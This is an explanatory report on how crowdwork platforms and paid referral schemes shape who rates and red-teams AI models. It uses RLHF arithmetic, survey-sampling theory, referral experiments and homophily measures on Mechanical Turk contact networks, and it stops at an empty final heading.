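# How referral networks and crowdwork platforms skew the people who rate and red-team AI models

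## Background: who rates and attacks AI models, and what a pool can be said to represent

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to continue text and then to behave like assistants. People guide much of that second stage. Developers pay raters, also called annotators or labelers, to compare, score or label the models' answers. They also bring in red-teamers, who try to make a model fail or misbehave so that engineers can fix the fault. Some developers consult public-input participants, members of the public who say how AI models should behave. The people whose judgements or attacks go into a single dataset or exercise make up its pool.

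A pool is always small next to the public that will use the model. Developers fill it through crowdwork platforms (websites where people sign up for small paid tasks), staffing firms, professional contacts, and referrals from people already on the job. Each route favours some people over others, and referrals tend to bring in people similar to those already there. Whether the pool can represent anyone outside it depends partly on how its members joined and partly on whom the developer claims they represent.

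### From a comparison to a model's behaviour

The work is fairly mundane. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset for teaching AI assistants discretion with personal information, recruited 599 people living in more than 20 countries through the crowdwork platform Prolific and paid them £10 an hour. For each of six cases, a rater read two long answers from an assistant, marked whether either leaked something sensitive or missed something relevant, chose the better one and explained the choice in at least twelve words. Raters saw an AI-written comparison of the two answers only after these steps, so that it could not anchor their first judgement.

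Preference data are records of which answer a rater judged better. Developers want them because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recognizing a good answer is far easier than writing one. Raters only judge the preferred answer better than the alternative shown, and sometimes both are wrong. Interfaces often let raters say how much better one answer is, but developers commonly reduce this to a choice of A or B before training.

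*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps by which raters' judgments shape a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, raters rank answers. If several raters saw the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a reward model, a second AI model that scores any possible answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

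A little arithmetic shows where the pool comes in. The usual reward model assigns answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ and treats the chance that a rater prefers A as

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices. If 70% of the pool prefers A, the best-fitting gap $r_A-r_B$ is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the language model shifts toward answers like A. If the developer had hired a pool in which 40% preferred A, the gap would be about −0.41 and the model would shift toward answers like B. The procedure does not account for who made up the 70%. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the pool's split still affects the result.

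Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, class both raters and red-teamers as "data workers", but a rater judges an answer, while a red-teamer provides an attack and the model's response to it. Nobody averages red-teamers' results, and an exercise succeeds if just one person in a hundred finds a serious fault, so the range of things people think to try matters more than how many people try each one. Public-input participants contribute before any outputs are judged. In Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise that Coyne discusses, an outside group of people supplied written principles and an AI model then judged outputs against them. A single sentence that such a group agrees on can govern a very large number of later judgments.

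AI models now make some of the comparisons between answers, programs check mathematics and code, and experts write rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision for answers that no program can verify. People still write or validate much of what these methods rely on, but Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

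### Samples, and how they go wrong

The target population is the group of people a pool is supposed to represent. In *Position*, which applies opinion survey methods to AI training data, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) ask whether this population is everyone who uses a model or everyone the model affects, and they leave the question open. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a language model to take clinical notes. The patient has a stake in the system despite never using it.

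A pool covers its target population if every part of that population has some way into it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, reports a gap in coverage. The researchers recruited participants on Prolific in several languages and found that education levels differed between the language groups. They tried to balance the samples, but the platform had too few Chinese participants to do this at scale. Careful selection from a platform's members cannot bring in people who never joined. The researchers add that many Prolific workers have long experience of rating AI outputs and good reason to pay attention, so they may not behave like the students whose exam preparation the study tried to imitate.

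In a probability sample, every member of the population has some chance of selection, and the researcher knows that chance. Langer Research, a polling firm, traces this criterion to a 1945 article by Hansen and Hauser. Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that the chances need not be equal, because a researcher who knows them can give each person the right weight afterwards. The researcher can also use them to calculate the likely error. In the early debates that Chasalow and Levy recount, the statistician Margaret Hogg stressed that random selection also gives grounds for trusting a sample on matters that nobody can check.

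Most rater pools are non-probability samples, meaning that nobody knows each person's chance of being selected. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) observe in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that crowdwork platforms often recruit much as opt-in online surveys do, by taking people who sign themselves up. Snowball sampling is a common type of non-probability sampling in which the first members recruit acquaintances, who then recruit theirs. People with many acquaintances are more likely to be recruited, by an unknown amount, and the first members strongly influence who joins later. Respondent-driven sampling limits and tracks referrals to try to estimate the unknown chances of selection.

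A sample's estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance is how much the estimate would change if one assembled another pool by the same method. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average estimate over many such pools. Mosteller and Elashoff, in *Errors*, record an old complaint that statisticians study variation between samples so closely that they neglect other errors, which are frequently more important. The complaint seems fair for rater pools, because hiring more people the same way reduces only the variance. Suppose people in one half of a population would call a certain remark offensive 60% of the time, and people in the other half 40% of the time, so the true rate is 50%. If four-fifths of the pool comes from the first half, the expected result is 56%. With 100 independent raters, the result will typically differ from 56% by about five points. With 10,000,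 it will typically differ by about half a point, which keeps it close to 56% rather than the true 50%.

Why was that pool wrong at all? Two conditions had to hold together: some trait affected who got in, and the same trait affected the judgement. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter illustrate this with a survey on health insurance that goes out in doctors' waiting rooms. People in waiting rooms are likelier to receive the survey and also likelier to have insurance, so the survey overstates coverage. Their labelling example is a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is both readier to accept a job labelling photographs of possible violations and readier to see a violation where others see none. Survey statisticians put the point in a formula. If $p$ is a person's chance of entering the pool, $\bar{p}$ the average chance, and $y$ the person's judgement, then to a close approximation

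$$\text{expected pool average} - \text{population average} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,y)}{\bar{p}}$$

In the example of the offensive remark, people in the first half were four times as likely to enter the pool, and the formula gives the same six points. The covariance in the numerator is zero if everyone has the same chance of entry or if the chance of entry is unrelated to the judgement, so a pool that overrepresents some people can still give a good answer.

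A pool's demographics alone are therefore not enough to judge whether its skew matters. A skewed pool is probably good enough for reading handwritten digits. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter suspect that skew affects RLHF much more, because which answer is better is a matter of opinion, and they cite evidence that raters' traits affect their labels. Conservative raters, for example, are less likely to flag anti-Black language. Even image labels can vary, since raters in the United States are more likely than raters in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image. In two other studies they cite, models trained on labels from different groups, such as women and men, made different predictions. Traits that nobody recorded are harder to account for. A form that asks for age, sex and country won't capture the cyclist's irritation, and a pool could match the census on all three and still have far too many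 cyclists.

### Writing down the claim

"Representative" is a poor word for deciding whether a pool is good enough. Chasalow and Levy trace its senses through a century of statistics and politics, find that they range from "typical" to "in proportion" to "inclusive", and conclude that the word is rarely enough on its own. Calling a pool representative can also give it more authority than it deserves. In the 1930s and 1940s George Gallup presented his polls to the American public as a scientific cross-section and a voice for the common man. But in the early years his interviewers filled quotas with people they found themselves, and the polls appear to have undersampled African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes. The first step in assessing any rater pool is to replace the word with a claim that names the target population, the judgement in question and the respect in which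 the pool is supposed to stand for that population. At least four such claims are in use, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

A claim that a pool mirrors a population in proportion has to specify which traits it covers, because no pool matches a population in every respect. The evidence would be a comparison of shares, such as the percentage of raters and the percentage of the model's users who live in India, repeated for the other traits that plausibly affect the judgement. The claim also needs an account of how the raters joined the pool, because some traits can't be compared. PrivacyAlign's figure of more than 20 countries would not support this claim, since a pool could span 20 countries with nine-tenths of its members in one of them. PrivacyAlign does not use the figure that way, and limits each person to six cases for the sake of diversity.

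Claiming that a pool contains every relevant group is different from claiming that it mirrors the population, and the two aims can conflict. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, separate samples that cover the whole range of cases from samples that match the population's distribution. A group that makes up 2% of the population would get about 12 places in a proportionate pool of 599, too few to say much about how its members judge, so a developer who cares about the group must recruit more than its share. Separate results for each group would support the claim of coverage, since an overall result can hide failures in particular groups. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tested whether AI judges could stand in for human raters on DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations whose raters fall into 13 groups by age, education, gender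 and race. Four AI models passed against the pool as a whole, but only one passed in every group, and the other three all failed among Latinx raters.

A claim that the pool has the needed expertise requires evidence of the raters' skill, not census figures. If the raters are checking a model's advice on medication doses, for example, the evidence would be their scores on test cases whose right answers are already known from another source. A job title is weaker evidence, though it is often the only kind available.

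Last, a developer may claim that the pool has the authority to decide for others. Coyne argues that a single rater has no such authority, and that a group could acquire it only if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has consented to let them decide. A developer could support the claim with a record of how the members were selected and a commitment to adopt the result, published before the exercise began. Developers seldom give explicit consent, and without consent even a perfectly representative group only provides information, which the developer may use or ignore.

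### What the raters are there to do

A developer's reason for asking people determines which of these claims it needs and what it means for the pool to be unrepresentative. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to settle. They may supply evidence about facts or about what some community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, so that their choice gives the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees.

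| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | Is an unrepresentative pool a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who will answer as the designers would | No. Likeness to the designers is intended |
| Give evidence about facts | People in a position to know | Only if the missing people know something that the others do not |
| Give evidence about opinion | A cross-section, or people who read the community's opinion well | Yes, for a cross-section |
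| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Yes. The group loses its standing to decide |

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is Coyne's main example of extension. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. According to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 22% of the workers who labelled the data were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi. That pool would be a strange sample of the world or of OpenAI's customers, but it is unobjectionable as a way to extend the researchers' judgement, provided that the screening worked.

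It may not have worked completely. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that the opinions of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to those of the annotators' demographic groups. The finding is a correlation, and the researchers' instructions might have pushed the models in the same direction as the raters' own views. Still, this result would be expected if people who agree with the designers on screening questions use their own judgement elsewhere. Coyne holds that worries about representativeness are "simply misplaced" under extension. That is right about the aim, but a developer with this aim still needs to check that the raters' backgrounds have not influenced the results.

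Anthropic's early RLHF work, also from 2022, differed in letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and in not filtering them by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating the raters as sources of evidence. Whether a word offends a community is a matter of its members' opinions, so a pool that leaves out half of them will misreport it. The pool's proportions are irrelevant to the factual question of whether a piece of advice would injure someone, but particular people may still be indispensable to answering it. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that often only the people exposed to a harm can see it coming. A pool without them lacks that knowledge, even if they are a small share of the public.

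Coyne calls combining authority with extension flatly inconsistent. A developer cannot remove raters for disagreeing with its staff and then present the remaining verdicts as the public's. Doing so seems to shift responsibility for the model's behaviour to the public while the developer keeps control. The pool's role also affects how to interpret a common quality check, the rate at which raters agree with one another. High agreement is a good sign if there is one right answer to find. In a pool that is supposed to represent the public's differences of opinion, it may only mean that the raters are alike.

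Raters don't always need to be a cross-section of the population. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes an investment firm that employs an economist to interpret news articles and trains a model to do the same. A pool of one is fine there because the firm wants that economist's reading. On factual questions, one expert can be as accurate as a large group of lay raters. If lay raters are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, a majority vote needs about forty of them to match a single expert who is right 90% of the time. On questions that most people get wrong, adding lay raters makes the majority vote less accurate. Even Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, who are survey specialists, tell their students that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks.

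American crop reporting relied on this principle for decades. In 1862 a farming magazine asked its readers in every town to pick one man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the new Department of Agriculture soon took over the method. According to Chasalow and Levy, these reporters were useful because they were unlike other farmers. In the 1920s the figures proved inaccurate, in part because neighbours had been misleading the reporters, so the department began asking farmers about their own farms instead. A reporter's exceptional judgement then became a drawback, because an exceptional farmer's fields are a poor guide to everyone else's. The department eventually moved to probability sampling.

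A rater can make the same switch within an afternoon. A nurse acts as an expert when checking a dose, but as a single user with a preference when choosing between a chatty tone and a formal one. The forty-to-one arithmetic also holds only if raters err independently, and experts who trained together and then recommended one another for the job may well share their mistakes.

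## Finding out how people entered a rater pool

To tell whether the doctors on a panel are strangers or classmates who recommended one another, someone with access to the records has to find out how each doctor joined.

### Reconstructing the recruitment

An audit of recruitment starts by listing every entry route, such as open job listings, recruiters' invitations, referral links, a crowdwork platform's task board and transfers from earlier projects. It then lists the filters in the order people met them. Some filters, such as needing an account on the platform or having to live in a country where it can pay, apply before anyone sees the job. Later ones include tests, interviews, trial shifts, selection for a particular project and dismissal for poor work. People also quit, which can change a pool as much as hiring does.

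For each filter, the auditor counts how many people from each route reached it and how many passed. The following example uses invented figures and only two routes.

| Stage | By referral | By open application |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Passed the interview | 600 | 1,800 |
| Joined the project | 300 | 270 |
| Judgements in the dataset | 60,000 | 27,000 |

Referred applicants were ten times as likely as others to join (30% against 3%). They were a tenth of the applicants but 53% of the raters, and because each of them did more work, they supplied 69% of the judgements. Their advantage arose at two steps. They were three times as likely to pass the interview and, among applicants who passed, about 3.3 times as likely to join the project. If the interviewers didn't know who had a referrer but the project's managers did, the advantage at each step probably needs a different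 explanation.

The auditor also needs a record of who referred whom, and when. These pairs form referral chains, in which each person recruits the next. The first person in a chain is the seed, and recruits who are the same number of referrals from a seed form a wave. Most of a pool may descend from a few seeds. Referral records miss word of mouth, so it helps to ask raters how they heard about the job and which other raters they already knew. The auditor should also keep basic data on the people each filter removed. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a skew came from who applied or from who was chosen.

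Companies already hold much of this information. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with paid experts, shows its referrers whether each recruit has signed up, applied, received an offer or started work. According to Mercor's *Referral Policy and FAQs*, a person with several applications can have several of these statuses at once, so an auditor would have to count people rather than applications.

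### Selection without referrals

Crowdwork platforms select people even without referrals. In spring 2026 CrowdGen, the platform of the data company Appen, was recruiting people to evaluate social media videos for a job called Project Thyme. According to CrowdGen's *Refer your friends and earn $20 per referral*, a rater had to pass a qualification and then evaluate 750 videos within two weeks, for $300. That is more than 50 videos a day, so the job suited people with free time during those two weeks. Raters also needed a way to be paid, such as PayPal, Payoneer or a bank account. The company gave out study guides for the qualification, so those who passed had probably just learned what it considered a good answer.

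Eligibility can also depend on location and education. Handshake restricts its AI work to students and graduates who are based in the United States and have permission to work there, according to its *Introduction to the MOVE Program*. Mercor treats a listing with no stated region as open only to people in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, reports that Mercor's experts came from more than 45 countries in October 2025, with the most from India. The default would exclude people in India, so a developer can learn very little about the pool for any one project from company-wide figures.

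Mercor's applicants go through a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which they can retake up to three times. Mercor then runs identity and background checks on those it selects. Some roles begin with a paid six-hour trial. According to Contrary Research, Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025 and had just over 30,000 active experts that October. Evidently most applicants never become active raters, though the two figures don't give an acceptance rate because their dates differ. Those who pass an interview can reuse the result for other suitable roles, which gives them a head start on later projects.

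Some filters select for traits unintentionally. Mercor requires a camera for the interview and advises applicants against using a VPN, which hides a user's location. People who guard their privacy may well drop out, which would matter if the raters had to judge whether an AI assistant shares too much.

Many employers on crowdwork platforms also screen by past ratings. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment*, hired people on the freelance marketplace oDesk and required an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Employers on oDesk rated so generously that this requirement removed only 16% of the workers who met the study's other criteria. But those criteria included having earned at least $50 on the site, which excluded all newcomers. Where answers are matters of opinion, workers with unusual views can also receive lower ratings, much as InstructGPT's screening favoured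 people who agreed with the researchers.

A platform without a referral scheme can still have a referral network. Workers on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) tell one another about good tasks on forums, and researchers have mapped some of these contacts. If a task reaches a forum early, its readers may fill most of the places before other people see it.

### Mercor's referral terms

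In May 2026 Mercor offered between $250 and $15,000 for each successful referral, paid as 20% of the recruit's earnings up to a cap. Under the October policy, the cap on hourly work is four times the recruit's hourly rate, so the payments stop after 20 paid hours. The referrer would get $424 for a recruit earning $106 an hour, the average pay Mercor advertised in May. A $15,000 payment would require an hourly rate of $3,750, so the top of the range presumably comes from contracts for which Mercor sets the cap separately.

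These rules reward referrers for finding many people. Once a recruit has worked 20 hours, the referrer earns nothing more if that person stays for a year or does excellent work. Mercor says it wants quality over volume and limits each referrer's link to 100 uses in 30 days, but that limit is still high. Researchers who use respondent-driven sampling usually let each person recruit about three others, so that no one's circle of friends dominates the sample. On a project with 200 raters, one busy Mercor referrer could supply a large part of the pool.

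The fee also depends on the recruit's pay. A referrer earns $800 for a doctor paid $200 an hour and $200 for a generalist paid $50 an hour, so referral chains will tend to lead to well-paid professions. Mercor encourages this by suggesting that members refer people with doctorates, medical degrees, law licences or Olympiad medals, and above all people they have worked with directly. Members can also upload their LinkedIn contacts. Mercor matches these with open roles and offers to approach the best matches on the member's behalf, which it calls a "warm intro". This process misses people who have the right knowledge but no LinkedIn profile.

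A recorded referral may link a recruit to an old colleague or to a stranger whose advertisement they answered. Anyone can refer people to Mercor, including those who have never worked for it, so some chains may start with a freelance recruiter who has never rated an answer. Referrers can buy job advertisements on LinkedIn if they don't use Mercor's name. If a recruit disputes the link, the referrer has to show that the two had communicated in both directions.

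Referral records also omit some friendships. Only the first referrer gets credit, so a recruit who knows five raters looks the same as one who knows only one. People generally have to claim a referral link within seven days of creating an account, and they can decline to confirm it. Under Mercor's *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions*, a candidate who had already applied cannot earn anyone a fee, so the records omit a friend who persuades a hesitant applicant to finish the process.

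Other data companies have different referral rules. Handshake pays the referrer 10% of the recruit's first project rate for up to 40 hours, which comes to the same maximum of four hours' pay, but only if the recruit works at least 10 hours. Its terms of service allow only people with an active contractor account to refer, so its chains do run from rater to rater. A referrer in India who recruits someone in the United States earns a share of the American rate, which makes it more profitable to extend a chain into richer countries. micro1's *Refer your network to help build the future of AI* offers flat fees of up to $3,000, lets anyone refer and sets no limit on the number of referrals. Alignerr pays part of the bonus only after the recruit has done 10 hours of labelling.

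A company can also use referrals to recruit from groups its rater pool lacks. CrowdGen prioritized recruits aged 50 and above for Project Thyme, presumably because the pool had too few of them. CrowdGen's *Egyptian Arabic project referral* offers a $25 gift card per recruit, up to six per referrer, which keeps any one person's contacts from dominating the pool.

Mercor does not publish the share of its raters who came by referral. The closest thing to a figure is in TBPN Digest's *Mercor scaled from 1m to 500m ARR in 17 months* (2025), an automated summary of an interview with the company's chief executive, which says referrals drive "the majority of sourcing". The source is weak, and "sourcing" might mean applicants or hires. Still, the share could easily be large. If referred applicants are ten times as likely as others to be hired, they would make up 34% of hires if they were 5% of applicants,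 and 77% if they were 25%.

### Why referred candidates get hired

Mercor advertises that referrals are "10× more likely to get hired", but it doesn't say whom it is comparing them with or at what stage it starts counting. Referred candidates could be better or keener, and favouritism could also contribute.

Pallais and Sands's experiments help to separate these explanations. In 2013 they hired freelancers in the Philippines, gave them a short task and asked them to recommend up to three other workers, without paying them for the recommendations. They invited the recommended workers to apply, along with a random sample of Filipino freelancers in the same wage range, and hired everyone who applied at $3 an hour or less. This let them see how applicants whom an ordinary employer would have rejected performed. J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market* gives the total sample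 for the three experiments as 1,266, including the referrers.

Workers with a referrer showed far more interest, with 68% applying compared with 6% of the random sample. An employer who counted from the invitation would see this elevenfold gap before assessing anyone.

Referred workers also did better work. The task was to answer questions about a table of flights every other day for 12 days. Referred workers submitted answers on 76% of the days, compared with about 63% for the others, even though the researchers had promised these referred workers that their referrers would never see the results. Letting the referrers see the results in a second group made no detectable difference. Four months later, the researchers set up what looked like an unrelated firm and offered a new job to all the workers except the referrers. Referred workers again submitted more often, by 11 percentage points,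 and 82% of them applied to continue, compared with 62% of the others. However, workers recruited by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did worse than those with no referrer.

Pallais and Sands then simulated an employer who hires the half of the applicants with the best predicted submission rates. Using only résumés, the employer would hire 58% of the referred applicants and 39% of the others. If the employer also knew who had a referrer, those figures would be 79% and 9%, a nearly ninefold gap without any favouritism. This extra information raised the hired workers' submission rate only from 78.5% to 79.1%, but it cut the share of hires without a referrer from about a third to about 7%.

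The "ten times likelier" figure doesn't necessarily mean that Mercor favours referred candidates. Its warm intros are available only for contacts its system has already identified as strong matches, which alone would raise the hiring rate for referrals. But preferential treatment is possible, because referrers can write a short endorsement, or vouch, that Mercor shows to the project team reviewing the candidates. Mercor's stated policy is to assess everyone on their qualifications, experience and interview. It could test whether vouches influence decisions by hiding them for a random half of candidates and checking whether referred candidates lose some of their advantage. If they do, the quality of the recruits' later work would indicate whether the vouches helped identify good workers.

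Employers have most reason to trust a referral when they can't easily check the work. *Job Market Inequality* reports that firms rely more on referrals for jobs that are difficult to monitor, and that this leads to fewer interviews and job offers for women because their referral networks are weaker. Deciding which of two chatbot answers is more tactful is very difficult to monitor.

The oDesk results may only partly carry over to raters. The referrers there were unpaid and could name three people, whereas Mercor pays for up to 100 link uses a month, which may well make people less choosy. The oDesk tasks also measured diligence on questions with right answers. Diligence is useful in any rater pool, but it isn't evidence that a rater's tastes are common.

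The experiments give one reason to worry about tastes. The researchers adjusted for the workers' experience, ratings, test results and other résumé items, and the gap in performance hardly changed. The referrers had evidently selected for something that no form recorded. Here it was reliability, but people may also choose friends for their outlook, which the forms wouldn't record either. Referrers and their recruits were also more likely than other pairs to share a gender, a home city or a past employer. All the recommended workers lived in the Philippines, as their referrers did, though the request that Pallais and Sands describe didn't mention a country.

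### Who refers, and whom

Sociologists have measured this likeness in ordinary workplaces by comparing referred applicants with those who applied on their own. Fernandez and Sosa's *Gendering the job* studied applicants for customer service jobs at a call centre. Rubineau and Fernandez's *Missing Links* (2013) compared the results with those from two other firms. The table gives the percentage of applicants who were women.

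| Workplace | No referrer | Referred by women | Referred by men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 65% | 75% | 56% |
| Manufacturing firm | 57% | 68% | 44% |
| High-tech firm | 37% | 49% | 26% |

In all three, the referrer's gender moved the share by roughly 10 points from where it would otherwise have been. The first column shows that the call centre job attracted mostly women anyway, so the fact that men there referred mostly women doesn't indicate a preference for the opposite sex.

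If women's referrals raise the share of women among referred applicants by as much as men's referrals lower it, the overall share depends on how many referrals each group makes. With a shift of exactly 10 points each way from the call centre's 65%, women's referrals would be 75% women and men's would be 55% women. If women make 65% of the referrals, matching their share of the staff, then 68% of the referred applicants will be women. The share stays at 65% if women and men make equal numbers of referrals, and falls to 63% if men make 60% of them.

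Some staff are more likely to refer people than others. At the call centre, 25.7% of women and 21.4% of men produced at least one referred applicant, though there was no reliable difference between the sexes at the manufacturing firm. At the firm that Fernandez and Castilla studied, employees who had been referred themselves were about four times as likely to refer somebody. In another study that Rubineau and Fernandez cite, a recruit's chance of leaving nearly doubled when the referrer left, so a data company that dismisses one rater may lose several others from the same referral chain.

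Rubineau and Fernandez simulated these habits in a firm of 333 employees that found half its applicants by referral. For a job that would otherwise be 65% women, recruiting this way had the same effect as a 12% bias toward women in hiring. That is almost three times the bias that Fernandez and Sosa had found in the call centre's actual interviews and offers. More than a third of the effect came from who referred and who stayed, and the rest came from people referring others of their own sex.

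An employer can influence which employees refer candidates, though it can't do much about their friendships. In the simulation, the effect fell from about 12% to under 3% when men referred more often than women and the ties between referrers and recruits had a stronger influence on who stayed. The number of referrals and people's tendency to refer their own sex did not change. This was the most favourable result from 64 combinations of settings, and Rubineau and Fernandez did not test it in a real firm.

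## Measuring homophily in a pool

Most of the call centre's applicants were women even without referrals. To find out whether referrals are narrowing a pool, an auditor first has to subtract the similarity among its members that would exist without referrals.

### Group sizes, contacts and invitations

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the classic review of research on homophily, uses "baseline homophily" for the similarity that group sizes alone would produce. Any similarity beyond that is "inbreeding homophily", which is homophily in the strict sense.

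*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of Egyptians who do small online tasks, many of them for AI developers. It found that 76% of these workers were men and that most of their ties to people in the technology sector were between men. If 76% of the contacts were also men and gender had no influence on who knew whom, 58% of the ties would be between men and 6% between women. The survey found 7% between women, so much of the pattern could simply reflect how few women do these tasks or work in the technology sector.

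An excess over the baseline doesn't prove that people prefer others like themselves. McPherson and colleagues include in inbreeding homophily the effects of schools, workplaces, clubs and other traits correlated with the one being measured. In *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009) used a model of how students make friends to separate whom students prefer from whom they meet. They found that students preferred friends of their own race and were also more likely to meet them.

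A recruiter then chooses whom to invite. If a rater knows five men and five women from an old job and invites only three of the men, the invitations are skewed even though the contacts are balanced. Crawford, Aronow and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of homophily and preferential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling*, call this preferential recruitment. It needs a different remedy from homophily. A company can reduce the effect of homophily by starting referral chains in several groups, but it has less control over which contacts people invite.

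According to McPherson and colleagues, race and ethnicity divide personal networks in the United States most strongly, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. In one national survey they cite, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named someone of another race. Confidants were much more mixed by gender, with about 70% as much mixing as in the general population. People connected in several ways also tend to be more alike, so a colleague who is also a friend will probably resemble the recruiter more than other colleagues do.

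### Two measures

The simplest measure compares how many ties cross between groups with how many would cross by chance. If a group makes up a share $q$ of the network and ties ignore the trait, each end of a tie belongs to the group with probability $q$, and so

$$\text{expected cross-group share} = 2q(1-q)$$

If a group makes up 30% of a network and ties form at random, 42% of ties are expected to link members to non-members. If only 25% do, there is homophily. With more than two groups, the expected share of ties between groups is one minus the sum of the squares of the groups' shares of the network.

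This gives a single figure for the whole network, which can hide a small group that keeps to itself. The second measure takes one group at a time. If $H$ is the share of the group's ties that stay inside it, the index is

$$I = \frac{H-q}{1-q}$$

The index is 0 if the fraction of the group's ties that stay inside it equals its share of the network, and 1 if all its ties stay inside. It is negative if members have fewer ties to one another than chance would give them. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), who credit the index to the sociologist James Coleman, show why $H$ is not enough. A group with 96% of its friendships inside the group has an index of only 0.20 if it makes up 95% of the population, but 0.96 if it makes up 5%.

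The index only partly removes the influence of group size. Currarini and colleagues fitted a curve to data from 84 American schools, and it gives an index of about 0.13 for a racial group with 5% of the students and about 0.52 for one with 45%. It is therefore risky to conclude that a small group is less cliquish than a large one because its index is lower.

### The contact map of Mechanical Turk

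The best map of contacts among crowdworkers comes from MTurk. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Suri and colleagues) found through interviews, surveys and platform data that crowdworkers help one another with paperwork and with finding good tasks. *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (Yin, Gray and colleagues, 2016) then tried to measure how common this contact was.

In August and September 2015, Yin and colleagues posted a task that paid $1 and took about ten minutes. Each worker chose a nickname, answered questions about themselves and their work, and exchanged nicknames with other workers they knew. They could then add a tie to any worker whose nickname they had. The researchers paid nothing extra for ties, so that nobody would invent them. They regard the 10,354 participants as close to a census of the workers active at the time.

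Only 1,389 of the workers (13.4%) had any tie. Together they had 5,268 ties, but half of them had just one or two each, while one had 321. Nearly 90% of the ties involved contact through online forums, where workers mostly discussed which tasks were worth doing.

Yin and colleagues compared the expected and actual shares of cross-group ties among the connected workers. For the forums, the two groups were people who used a forum and people who didn't.

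| Trait | Expected cross-group ties | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 25% | 11% |
| Time on MTurk | 84% | 81% |
| Reddit's HITsWorthTurkingFor | 50% | 30% |
| MTurkGrind | 41% | 23% |
| TurkerNation | 25% | 18% |
| MTurkForum | 36% | 25% |
| Facebook groups | 18% | 17% |

All the differences except the one for Facebook were statistically significant, though the difference for time on MTurk was small. Yin and colleagues found no strong, consistent homophily by age, gender or education.

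Indian workers made up 13.0% of the connected workers, and 58.0% of their ties were to other Indians, which gives an index of about 0.52. For US workers the shares were 85.7% and 94.3%, which gives an index of about 0.60. The US figure is probably too high, because both measures assume that all groups have about the same number of ties per person. Connected US workers averaged 8.2 contacts and those elsewhere averaged 4.0, so US workers accounted for about 92.5% of all tie ends. Using that share as $q$ lowers their index to about 0.24.

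The same problem can hide homophily. Facebook users were 10% of the connected workers but had about 15% of the tie ends. Given that share, about 26% of ties would link users with non-users by chance, but only 17% did. Also, 45% of the ties held by users of the Facebook groups were to one another, so the groups probably were a cluster after all.

Most MTurk workers appeared to be independent of one another, which is useful for anyone collecting judgements there. But the 13.4% counted as connected is better read as a minimum. Some workers surely had contacts with whom they hadn't exchanged nicknames, and 55.5% of the unconnected workers used forums, where they could read the same advice as others. Connected workers also tended to find the task earlier, so they may make up a larger share of the raters on jobs that fill quickly.

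The clusters would also be easy to overlook. A table of raters by age, gender and education could look ordinary even if a third of them had come from one forum. Clusters by country would be easier to notice, since developers usually record where raters live.

MTurk showed little of the homophily by age and education that is common elsewhere, probably in part because people on a forum often know little about each other beyond a username. Referrals between former coworkers are closer to the ordinary friendships that McPherson and colleagues reviewed, and at the workplaces in the previous section, people referred others of their own gender more often than chance would predict. An expert pool built on referrals may therefore have the demographic clustering that MTurk lacked.

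The MTurk data are more than a decade old and predate the trade in preference data for chatbots. No comparable map of Prolific's members or of paid expert raters seems to have been published since. More recently, Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) reported in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* on a survey of 100 workers on the crowdwork platform Toloka. Respondents felt cut off from other workers and wanted more contact. One worker in Egypt, however, told Raymond and colleagues about starting a Facebook group for users of a Microsoft crowdwork platform and now having about 20 groups, some on WhatsApp. A few such people could connect a large part of a pool.

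### Measuring homophily in a referral log

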